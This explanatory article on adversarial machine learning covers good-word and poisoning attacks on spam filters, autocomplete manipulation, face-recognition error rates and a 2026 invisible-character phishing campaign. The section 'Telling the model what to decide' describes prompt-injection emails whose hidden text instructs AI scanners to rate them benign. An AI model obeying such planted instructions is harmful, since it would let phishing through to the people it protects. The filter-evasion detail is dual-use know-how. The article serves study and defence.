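# How attackers exploit spam filters, autocomplete and face recognition

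## How the three systems learn and where attackers can reach them

Spam filters, autocomplete and face recognition all use machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. A spam filter separates unwanted email from legitimate email (called ham). Autocomplete suggests the rest of a search, a sentence or a line of code. Face recognition judges whether two images show the same person. Because the rules come from data, anyone who can influence the data, or study how the system responds to it, can attack the system in ways that ordinary software does not allow. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the attacks exploit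 the "statistical, data-based nature" of the systems.

### Spam filters

The simplest learned spam filter breaks a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it treats as single units. It starts from a collection of mail that people have already sorted, and counts how often each token turns up in spam and how often in ham. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, set out the version known as naive Bayes. For a message x with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes

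log [P(spam | x) / P(ham | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | ham)]

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. Each token on the right adds a fixed amount, which is positive if the token is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ham. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that tokens occur independently of one another within each class. This assumption is false for real language but does surprisingly little harm. The filter then compares the total with a threshold. Someone who minds losing a real message much more than seeing an advertisement will set the threshold high.

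Suppose, for illustration, that spam and ham arrive equally often, that "prize" is 20 times as common in spam as in ham, and that "claim" is 5 times as common. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying ratios, so the odds that a message with both words is spam are 100 to 1, and a filter that blocks anything above 20 to 1 will stop it. If the spammer adds "meeting", a word 10 times as common in ham as in spam, the odds fall to 10 to 1 and the message gets through with its offer unchanged.

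SpamBayes, a filter that researchers have attacked in detail, works similarly and ignores word order. It gives every token a score between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam), combines the scores with a standard statistical test, and compares the result with two thresholds to classify the message as spam, ham or "unsure" (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010, *The security of machine learning*).

A working mail service uses other checks alongside the sum, such as the reputation of the sending server, proof that the message comes from the domain it claims, and inspection of links and attachments. Large providers also use far more complex text models than naive Bayes. But the sender still writes the text. Barreno and colleagues assume an attacker who can put anything in the body of a message but has only limited control over the headers, the lines that record its sender and route. If the filter retrains on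 incoming mail, that attacker can also influence what it learns, because messages from strangers can become training data.

### Autocomplete

To exploit autocomplete, an attacker has to get a phrase onto its short list of suggestions. A search engine draws that list mainly from what other people have typed. According to Google's help pages, its systems look for common queries that match the letters entered so far, and also consider the language, the location of the query, surges of interest, and the user's past searches. They may also predict single words and phrases, based on real searches and word patterns from across the web. Automated filters try to block predictions that are violent, hateful, sexually explicit, disparaging or dangerous, and staff remove any that get through and break Google's policies, along with close variants.

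Phone keyboards, email programs and code editors often rely on a language model instead. This is a program that assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The crudest kind just counts: if "see you" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "tomorrow" follows it 300 times, then "tomorrow" gets a probability of 0.3. A neural network replaces the counts with a calculation that also copes with sentences it has never met, but the output is the same sort of ranked list. For a longer continuation w₁ … wₙ after a context c, the model multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

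P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

An attacker who wants autocomplete to suggest a certain phrase has to make it rank above the other possible completions. They can try to do this by adding searches if the system learns from searches, or by adding text if it learns from text. Rare beginnings should take less effort than common ones because they have fewer competing completions. The ranking can also reveal private information. If a model gives a surprisingly high probability to one ending of an unusual sentence, one possible reason is that the training text included somebody's private message containing that sentence.

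### Face recognition

Face recognition begins with a neural network that turns a picture of a face into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on photographs of known people until images of the same person produce similar embeddings and images of different people produce dissimilar ones. To compare embeddings a and b, the system computes a similarity score, commonly the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), sometimes rescaled. It accepts the pair as a match if the score reaches a threshold. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research, reports that thresholds can be set between 0 and 1 and that some police systems that scan live video use 0.6. Vendors scale their scores differently, so thresholds can't be compared across products.

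The threshold, T, governs two kinds of error, which Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* defines:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, because their scores reach T.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects, because their scores fall below T.

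Suppose the system compares ten same-person pairs and ten different-person pairs, again with invented scores. The three lowest same-person scores are 0.52, 0.58 and 0.66, and the two highest different-person scores are 0.55 and 0.63. With T at 0.5, the system accepts two different-person pairs and rejects no same-person pairs. At 0.6, it accepts one different-person pair and rejects two same-person pairs. At 0.7, it accepts no different-person pairs but rejects three same-person pairs. Only a better network, which separates the two groups of scores further, reduces both kinds of error at once.

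The effect of a false match rate depends on the task. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks, while identification searches for a face among many. If one in a million comparisons between strangers produced a false match, a search of 19 million images would produce about 19 on average. The right threshold also depends on how people review the results. In its slides on identification tests, NIST associates a working threshold with automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in. A detective reviewing a list of candidates by hand can tolerate more wrong faces, at least in principle.

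British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. At the setting police use, the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches where the database held one. The Home Office says that, in a limited set of circumstances, the software was also more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, gives false positive identification rates (the share of searches for someone absent from the database that still return a person) of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the testers found these rates at a lower setting, so they and the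 99% figure describe different configurations.

In response to the findings, the National Police Chiefs' Council told forces to raise the threshold, and searches then produced fewer matches, according to Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access To Deeply Flawed Facial*. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained about losing potential suspects and got the change reversed. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. In the meantime, trained staff must review every candidate, but human review is an uncertain safeguard. As of March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had followed a mistaken face match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition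 Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

### Four kinds of exploitation

The mistakes in the police searches happened without an attacker. An attacker tries to cause mistakes, and usually starts by targeting an assumption that Barreno and colleagues call stationarity: the data a system processes in use come from the same distribution as the data it learned from. A person with some control over either set of data can make that assumption false.

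In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input and leaves the trained system alone. Adding "meeting" in the spam example is evasion, and so is wearing a pattern that keeps a camera system from recognising the wearer. The attacker tries to push a score across a threshold. Someone avoiding a watchlist wants a low similarity score, while an impostor trying to unlock a phone wants a high one. Some attackers bypass the camera and feed false video to a remote identity check.

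Poisoning changes what the system learns. An attacker might send mail that the filter will later train on, or publish text that a language model's developers will collect. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that counts single words will tend to admit the advertisement if it has learned to treat the harmless version as legitimate. The trick depends on the filter retraining before the campaign starts, and it works less well for words that are very strong signs of spam.

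Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 worst-case result by Kearns and Li on how much training data an attacker must control. If a learner has to keep its error rate below ε, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the examples can in general prevent it from doing so once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 1%, that is slightly under 1% of the examples. The theorem applies to one formal model of learning and assumes the most damaging choice of examples, so it does not predict how much an attack will harm a given filter.

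A backdoor is a narrower form of poisoning, in which the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The system otherwise works normally, so the damage is hard to notice. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later input, because the trigger has to appear in both.

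In extraction, the attacker queries a trained system or examines its stored contents to recover private data, such as a sentence from somebody's messages or a likeness of a face on file. Barreno and colleagues point out that the way a spam filter treats certain keywords may also reveal something about the contents or senders of the mail its owner normally receives. Vassilev and colleagues place extraction in a broader class of privacy attacks, which also includes copying details of the model itself.

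In misuse, the system works correctly. For example, someone photographs a stranger, searches for the face, and gets the right name. Improving the system's accuracy makes this worse. Vassilev and colleagues list misuse only for generative AI (systems that produce text or images), and by it they mean people getting round a developer's restrictions on the output. Searching for a stranger's face may not involve getting round any restrictions, so the defences have to come from limits on who may search and which photographs a database may hold, and from the law.

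### Classifying an attack

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes. The first is influence, where a *causative* attack alters the training data and an *exploratory* attack exploits the system as it stands. The second is security violation, where an *integrity* attack lets something harmful through and an *availability* attack stops the system from serving legitimate users. The third is specificity, which runs from *targeted* attacks, aimed at one message or person, to *indiscriminate* ones, where any failure will do. The axes are independent, so they give eight classes of attack, though Barreno and colleagues regard each axis as a spectrum.

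| System | Attack | Influence | Security violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Someone sends junk mail full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Autocomplete | Someone submits one search many times, so that it appears as a suggestion | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
| Face recognition | A wanted person wears patterned glasses, so that a camera system finds no match | Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted |

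Outside spam filtering, it is safer to classify an attack by its consequence than by whether it causes a false positive or a false negative. Barreno and colleagues designed their scheme for programs that divide inputs into harmful and harmless, with "positive" meaning harmful, so they link integrity attacks to false negatives. On a phone that unlocks by face, a positive result means that the owner is present, so the error that admits an intruder is a false positive. Autocomplete does not divide inputs this way, so its entry in the table relies on the wider definition of Vassilev and colleagues, for whom an integrity attack makes a system's predictions serve the attacker's objective.

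Causative attacks correspond closely to poisoning. Exploratory attacks include evasion, but also some attacks that hardly involve the learned model. In one example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge mailing, and the bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. The filter may have judged every one of those replies correctly. The original violations had no separate category for extraction, although Barreno and colleagues suggested the leakage of personal information as a research topic. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of the field by Biggio and Roli, lists privacy as a third violation beside integrity and availability. Misuse fits none of the three well, since the system does what its makers built it to do.

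### What the attacker knows

An attack that works for someone who has the complete model may be useless to an outsider, so researchers state how much they assume the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (the properties of the input that the system measures), the learning algorithm, and the parameters (the numbers set by training). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, and Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study this case is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs and see outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design of a network but not its parameters.

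Biggio and Roli observe that even when a system is a black box, an outsider knows what it is for, and hence roughly what data it learned from and which changes to the input could matter. For example, an outsider can guess that a spam filter analyzes words and that a face recognition network analyzes pixels. The attacker can then train a substitute model on similar data, use full knowledge of the substitute to design an attack, and try that attack on the real target. Attacks that work on one model often work on another. The attacker can also probe the target by sending test inputs and learning from the answers. Keeping the training data secret and limiting the feedback make both methods harder, but Barreno and colleagues warn that prior knowledge combined with probing may still be enough for an attack.

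### Why the research began with spam

Researchers who studied spam filtering faced opponents who were already adapting. Dalvi and colleagues recall that naive Bayes filters did well until spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Filters changed to catch these tricks, and spammers moved on to others. Some learning methods at the time allowed for gradual change in the data, but Dalvi and colleagues argued that they were inadequate because they did not allow the change to depend on the filter itself, as it does when spammers alter their messages because the filter blocks them.

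Biggio and Roli describe one round of the contest between spammers and defenders. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where filters that analysed only text could not detect it. Defenders compiled signatures of known spam images and used software to extract the text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distorted letters websites use to block bots, and defenders turned to classifiers trained on the images' visual properties. The volume of image spam later fell, but spammers kept inventing other tricks.

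Biggio and Roli date the field of adversarial machine learning to the work of Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, a decade before similar findings about neural networks for images made the field widely known. They mention one earlier related result, a demonstration that fake fingerprints could fool fingerprint readers. Poisoning research also started in computer security. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms and a 2008 attack on a spam filter. The filters in those early experiments are now obsolete, but NIST's 2025 terminology still classifies attacks by much the same criteria of goal, capability and knowledge.

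Dalvi and colleagues treated the contest as a game in which both sides have costs. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, if only because a garbled advertisement sells less. The spammer therefore looks for the set of changes that costs least while bringing the total below the threshold, and makes them only if getting the message through is worth more than they cost. In the invented example above, the changes would have to cut the odds from 100 to 1 down to 20 to 1. The filter can then adjust its rule to allow for those changes in advance, and the spammer has to look for new ones. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's probabilities. They concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess.

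## Adding innocent text to get spam past a filter

A spammer can leave the offer in a message unchanged and add words that usually appear in legitimate email. In a filter that adds up token weights, such as naive Bayes, these words offset the suspicious ones. Researchers call this a good-word attack.

Most of the difficulty for the spammer is in finding the right words to add. Suppose a message scores +6 against a threshold of 0, and each added word contributes −0.2. Thirty words would bring the score exactly to the threshold, and a thirty-first would take it below. If the spammer knew of words worth −0.6 each, 11 would be enough. But if the added words turned out to be worth +0.05 each, 31 of them would raise the score to 7.55 and make the message easier to catch.

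### The 2005 experiments

*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many words the attack needs. Lowd and Meek tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter (better known as logistic regression). Both add up word weights, but the second sets all its weights together, instead of one at a time, so that the totals best predict the labels in the training mail. The messages came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label their email. The filters were trained on 500,000 messages and tested on 10,000 later ones, sent to different people.

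The researchers set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. That sounds excessive, but they attributed some of it to users who had labelled messages wrongly. The filters were more vulnerable in a brief trial at 5%, presumably because a spam message's score doesn't have to drop as far to get past a filter that blocks less mail.

In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words will help. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages to see which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek calculated from the filters' weights how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, and the table shows their results. For passive attacks, it shows the result for the most effective source of words.

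| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Spam becomes easier to catch | Spam becomes easier to catch |
| Common English words | 898 words | 845 words |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| The first good words that testing finds | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| The strongest good words that testing finds | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

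The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but adding nine well-chosen words got half of its blocked spam through. Its strongest indicator of legitimate email had nearly five times the weight of the strongest in the naive Bayes filter, so a spammer who could find such words needed few of them. Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with smaller weights, which raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still easier to attack than naive Bayes.

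### Why random words fail

A word lowers the spam score only if it is more common in ham than in spam. In a naive Bayes filter, a word that occurs in 2% of ham and 1% of spam has a weight of log(1/2), or about −0.69. If it occurs in 2% of ham and 3% of spam, its weight is log(3/2), or about +0.41. Lowd and Meek found that the average dictionary word had a positive weight in both of their filters. They attributed this to spam already making up most email and many spammers already padding it with random words. Very common English words helped only slightly, because they are common in spam too. To build the successful passive lists, Lowd and Meek compared ordinary English text with an archive of spam and kept the words with the highest ratio of frequency in the English text to frequency in the spam.

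Later summaries of these results differ. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) states that Lowd and Meek showed both random and common words to be ineffective. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) states that random words backfired and that common words worked better but required as many as 1,000 additions. The second summary is closer to the data, although the totals for common words ranged from 845 to 2,110, depending on the source and the filter. Calling common words ineffective may still be reasonable, since few advertisements can carry a thousand extra words in plain view.

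Other experiments of the time gave mixed results. In a 2004 test, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He also describes work by Wittel and Wu, who got spam past SpamBayes by adding 100 random words but failed against another filter, CRM-114. Critics objected that their test messages had very little header information, which most such filters use. Graham-Cumming noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter tended to say random words worked, while makers of Bayesian filters said they did not. He had a stake in the question too, as a member of the project behind POPFile, a Bayesian filter.

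Whether added words get spam past a filter depends on the mail the filter was trained on. Random words should fail if the training spam was already full of them, and Lowd and Meek found that they did. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that even words the filter treats as innocent would be hard to find, because the most innocent words in a person's mail are friends' names and terms from work, which a spammer cannot guess. His argument is reasonable for a filter trained on one person's mail. But Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users, as a large provider might, and the same list of words works against every mailbox such a filter protects.

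### Finding good words by testing

The active attack starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The attacker changes the accepted message one word at a time, first removing its original words and then adding words from the spam, until the filter blocks it. The filter only just blocks this final version, since it accepted the previous one, which differs by a single word. The attacker then tests each candidate word by adding it alone to the final version, and counts the word as good if the message gets through.

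To find the strongest words, the attacker adds a good word and a spam word to a message. If the message gets through, the good word outweighs the spam word. The attacker can rank the good words by repeating this with different spam words, but that takes more than 60,000 tests. Lowd and Meek thought that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

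In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get a particular message past any filter that adds up word weights, using at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests required grows only polynomially with the number of words. The attacker starts from a message the filter accepts and works back towards the spam, undoing every unnecessary change and replacing two changes with one wherever the filter still accepts the result. In their trials on spam, a list of 1,000 words worked almost as well as a dictionary of 23,000.

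### Retraining and judging a message in parts

Retraining the filter was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They added words to each test spam message, drawn at random from a list of 1,000 good words, stopping as soon as it got through. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam under this attack, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. They then retrained each filter on 5,000 messages in which the spam had been padded in the same way, and tested it on another 5,000. Both filters returned to within 1.5% of their original performance or better.

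This test favoured retraining, because the spam used for retraining and testing drew on the same word list, and Lowd and Meek chose how heavily to weight the new examples by seeing what worked best on test data. Jorgensen and colleagues also found that retraining helped, but warned that it works only when the new spam contains the same good words as the old. Frequent retraining also gives spammers a chance to corrupt the examples, for instance by falsely reporting spam as legitimate.

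Jorgensen and colleagues proposed judging the parts of a message separately. Their method, multiple-instance learning, treats an email as a collection of parts and classifies the whole as spam if any part is spam. If the filter gives the parts spam probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability for the whole message is

P(spam | message) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the part of a message containing the offer has a spam probability of 0.95 and the innocent part 0.10. The whole message then has a probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.955. If the spammer adds good words that bring the innocent part down to 0.01, the total falls only to 0.9505. The total cannot fall below 0.95, however many good words the spammer adds.

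The defence works only if the good words and the offer end up in different parts. Jorgensen and colleagues got the best results by grouping a message's words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate email, and neutral ones. They sorted 36,674 emails by date, divided them into 11 batches, trained filters on each batch and tested them on the next. Adding 500 good words to half of the spam reduced the share of all spam that an ordinary naive Bayes filter caught from 98% to 50%, which suggests that nearly all of the padded messages got through. For the filter that grouped words by type, the share fell from 96% to 93%.

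Simply cutting each message into an upper and a lower half worked much less well. That filter fell from 97% to 67%, and to 51% when the researchers scattered the good words through the message instead of putting them at the end. They also tried ignoring innocent words, which made the attack useless, but the filter then caught at most 76% of spam. A filter needs evidence of innocence to tell spam from legitimate mail, so it must give some weight to words that a spammer can copy.

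In the harshest test, the attacker knew the training mail and every word the filter measured, and added all the words that suggested legitimate mail to every spam message. Ordinary filters then caught less than 6% of spam. The filter that sorted words by type still caught 74%, but almost a quarter of the messages it flagged were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes, though they thought no real spammer would know so much.

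### Limiting what a spammer can learn

An active attack needs feedback on which messages get past the filter. Graham-Cumming tried one in 2004, putting a remote image in each message so that he could tell when it was opened. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through. Blocking remote images stopped this attack, and he concluded that withholding all feedback, including delivery failure notices, easily defeats active attacks.

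At a large webmail service, a spammer can open an account and look in the inbox to see whether a test message got through. Drawing on experience with Gmail, Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends giving as little feedback as possible, delaying it, and never revealing the filter's confidence. He also recommends limiting how many tests any account or internet address can make. Suppose a service allowed each account 100 test messages a day. The more efficient attack on naive Bayes, which needs 3,083 tests, would take one account 31 days, but 31 accounts could finish it in one day. Bursztein acknowledges this weakness and says such limits are a major reason criminals trade in fake accounts and hijacked computers.

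Having the filter give random wrong answers some of the time does not help much either. Lowd and Meek pointed out that the attacker can repeat each test and average the results, while ordinary users suffer the extra mistakes.

Bursztein also advised combining different kinds of detection. Gmail used a linear classifier and a neural network alongside a system that tracked senders' reputations. Adding innocent words may lower a message's text-based spam score, but a new sender would still lack a good reputation.

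### Hidden newsletters and novels

Most of the filters in these experiments are no longer used, but the method has outlasted them. Lowd and Meek predicted that if filters learned to spot lists of unrelated words, spammers would search the internet for whole paragraphs containing many good words. Spammers also learned to hide the added text from readers. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when an email had several attachments of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last. He filled the first one, which readers would not see, with the names of reputable websites.

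In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, published two recent examples aimed at filters that use AI. The code of one message, a fake cloud storage renewal, contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in text of size zero. Bertiger and Wescott think the attacker took it from a public archive of marketing emails, hoping that a filter would recognise the style of a message that had not been marked as spam. The other, a fake health insurance notice, contained a passage from an online romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. With this kind of padding, the attacker leaves the suspicious words intact and tries to outweigh them, rather than breaking them up with invisible characters.

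Bertiger and Wescott say that whether this works depends on how rich the hidden text is and how weak the other warning signs are. Sublime's product caught both messages. For the storage scam, it relied on the impersonated brand, urgent language, suspicious links and a sender it had not seen before. Wescott told the trade publication IT Brew, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine circumstances in which it would. He had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview.

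Sublime sells protection against these emails, and its article promotes that product. The company also might not know about some messages that fooled its filter. The samples are good evidence that criminals use hidden padding, but they reveal little about how often it gets past other filters.

### Telling the model what to decide

Bertiger and Wescott call hidden padding prompt injection, which is correct if the term covers any text placed in a language model's input to change its output. But padding works by giving the model misleading evidence, which is different from an instruction to reach a particular conclusion. Padding can also fool a naive Bayes filter, whereas an instruction to classify the message as safe works only on a model that might follow it. A naive Bayes filter would count the instruction's words like any others.

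SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from September 2025 that supposedly contained an invoice from Booking.com. Hidden text instructed any language model reading the email to classify it as benign and included a ready-made assessment of low risk, surrounded by irrelevant comments in several languages. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw from 2022. The security company StrongestLayer, which reported the email, said it bypassed AI scanners, but the article gives no success rate.

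*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that combined both methods. The email opened with a fake document-sharing notice and a long blank space, followed by text that imitated technical data from a web browser and was written as if an AI assistant were already describing its own task. Scholten and Filar, who also work for Sublime, think this text was meant to make a scanner overlook the phishing link, though they allow that part of it could have been a tracking marker. The attacker then added an unrelated customer support conversation as ordinary padding. Scholten and Filar say padding accounts for almost all of the prompt injection they see in real email.

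A public contest suggests how often direct instructions succeed, although the target was a defended AI email assistant, not a spam filter. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed about 460,000 entries. The defences detected just under half. Another 47% got past the defences but did not make the assistant do anything, and only 0.7% achieved the attacker's whole aim. The half that went undetected matters most to someone who only wants to get past a filter.

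Detecting such instructions also produces false alarms, because harmless emails can contain the same phrases. When Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on two collections of attacks, it flagged 65% of a set of harmless texts with suspicious wording. After they added similar harmless texts to the training data, it flagged 0.6%.

### Tests on neural filters in 2025

Two studies from 2025 tested added text on filters that do more than count words. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained two small language models, GPT-2 from 2019 and BERT from 2018, as spam filters. They chose the words to add without access to either model, by attacking a simpler substitute classifier and keeping influential words that appeared only in legitimate messages. This gave 11 words for emails from the energy company Enron and 23 for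 LingSpam, a collection based on a linguistics mailing list. They inserted the words at different points in spam messages, either as a list or within sentences.

After two rounds of training, the filters missed between 1% and 3% of unaltered spam. When innocent text was added at the beginning, they missed all of the spam in both collections, whether the text took the form of sentences or lists. They missed 33% to 52% when the text was added after the first sentence, and 2% to 10% when it was added at the end. Sentences were slightly more effective than lists overall.

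Tang and Li's filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message. This could explain at least part of the result more simply than their suggestion that text near the beginning colours how a language model interprets what follows. The sentence they added to the Enron spam has 27 words and 7 punctuation marks, so it takes up at least 34 tokens. When it came first, the filter probably read little or none of the spam, and when it came at the end of a longer message, the filter didn't read it at all. The test therefore shows that a spammer can defeat a filter that reads only the opening of a message by filling that opening with innocent text, but it is weak evidence about language models that read the whole email. In 2008, Jorgensen and colleagues found that one of their filters seemed to resist padding at the end of messages largely because it stopped reading after 2,500 bytes. When they let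 it read 10,000 bytes, the share of spam it caught under attack fell to 63%.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested six neural filters, including DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They added a sentence of legitimate text, chosen by the spam scores of its words, to Enron spam. According to the counts in their results, five of the filters let through 1% to 5% of the spam before the attack and 3% to 18% after it. A simple network with no mechanism for handling word order was the most affected, followed by DistilBERT at 16%. The published figures for the sixth filter, a convolutional network, are probably a mistake, because they show no missed spam and 2,742 wrongly blocked legitimate emails, although the attack changed only spam.

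Deleting words got far more spam past the filters than adding a sentence did. When Hotoğlu and colleagues removed the words with the highest spam scores, the six filters let through between 28% and 72% of the spam. They found these words by running each word on its own through one of the filters and recording its spam score. They call this a black-box attack, but it requires the numerical scores that Bursztein advises providers to withhold.

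They also had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails. Five of the filters classified only 32% to 46% of these correctly, which is worse than chance, while DistilBERT got 71% right. The labels in the results conflict with the explanation in the text, so it is unclear how many of the errors were missed spam and how many were blocked legitimate mail. The emails were also entirely new and differed in style from the Enron messages used to train the filters, so the result is weak evidence about padding.

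### Whether the altered message is still useful

A spammer gains nothing by getting past the filter if the recipient deletes the message. Tang and Li recognise this problem, though they did not test it on readers. In their experiments, the additions worked best at the beginning of the message, where a recipient would immediately see an irrelevant sentence full of strange names. Additions at the end are less conspicuous but had little effect. The words are also hard to reuse. The words for the Enron collection include the name of Enron's own trading website, and those for LingSpam include "phonetic" and "grammar". A spammer writing to the general public has no equivalent list, although one attacking a single company might be able to compile one.

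Deleting words has a more obvious drawback, since the words that most clearly mark a message as spam are often the ones that state the offer. In the 2025 tests, an altered message counted as a success if the filter accepted it, even if it could no longer sell anything.

If attackers hide the added text, as they did in Sublime's samples, the recipient sees only the scam. The padding can then be as long as the attacker likes, so even words that barely lower the spam score are useful. At −0.01 per word, the message in the opening example would need 601 added words to get below the threshold. That much padding would look absurd if it were visible, but it is only a page or two of text. The drawback is that a filter can compare a message's code with what appears on the screen. Legitimate marketing emails sometimes hide a line of preview text, so hidden text alone is weak evidence of spam, but a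 storage bill has no obvious reason to contain the terms of a shoe sale. Sublime's AI analyst cited the irrelevant story in the health insurance email as a sign that the sender was trying to evade filters.

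## Invisible characters inside words: a phishing campaign of 2026

In February 2026 someone began sending more than a million emails a day offering loans to businesses. The emails had an invisible character inside words such as "funding". The words looked normal on the screen, but a filter searching for "funding" would not find it.

Microsoft described the campaign in September 2026 and classed the emails as phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Its researchers found the emails with a rule they had written to detect hidden instructions for AI assistants, spelled out in a little-used set of invisible characters. When the number of matches jumped, they examined a sample and found that the characters were splitting up words and did not spell out instructions.

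### The size and rhythm of the campaign

The rule matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. In the first weeks, weekday totals ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million, peaking on 26 February. They had fallen by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply after Friday 15 May, with a small number of messages continuing into June. According to TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, Microsoft gives two different peak dates, 11 and 26 February. The two are compatible because the earlier date comes from a chart that covers only a week on either side of the campaign's start.

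The campaign almost stopped every weekend, which Microsoft considers typical of equipment that sends bulk mail on a schedule. Weekday sending would also suit an offer aimed at business owners, who are more likely to read it at work.

The emails came from about 150 domains whose names recombined a few words such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". On 9 February the busiest domain sent 30,442 messages, only about 2% of the day's total, so blocking any one domain would have made little difference. The sender relayed the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service that replaces links in its customers' emails with links to its own tracking domains, and could therefore benefit from the service's good reputation. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92% of the volume came from a single range of internet addresses, which a filter could not simply block because legitimate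 newsletters come from it too.

ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives a message the same verdict with or without the invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. If the system worked that way in February, the characters did not help the sender get past ActiveCampaign. In its statement, the company did not explain why it carried the emails for fourteen weeks. It may have done so because an offer of a business loan looks much like ordinary marketing.

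The wider campaign began before the sender started inserting invisible characters. According to TNW, the security company Fortra described it in September 2025, when the sender was using the same service to target applicants for loans from the US Small Business Administration. Microsoft says the campaign continued after the sender stopped inserting the characters.

### How one character splits a word

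Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. Some characters control formatting and are normally invisible. A soft hyphen, for example, marks where a long word may break at the end of a line. The campaign used Unicode's Tags block, a set of invisible counterparts to ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode created the block to label the language of a text, and it was later used in some emojis too, as Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* recounts. The sender put the invisible counterpart of a space between "fun" and "ding".

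A rule that looks for the exact word "funding" needs those seven letters in a row, so one extra character among them prevents a match.

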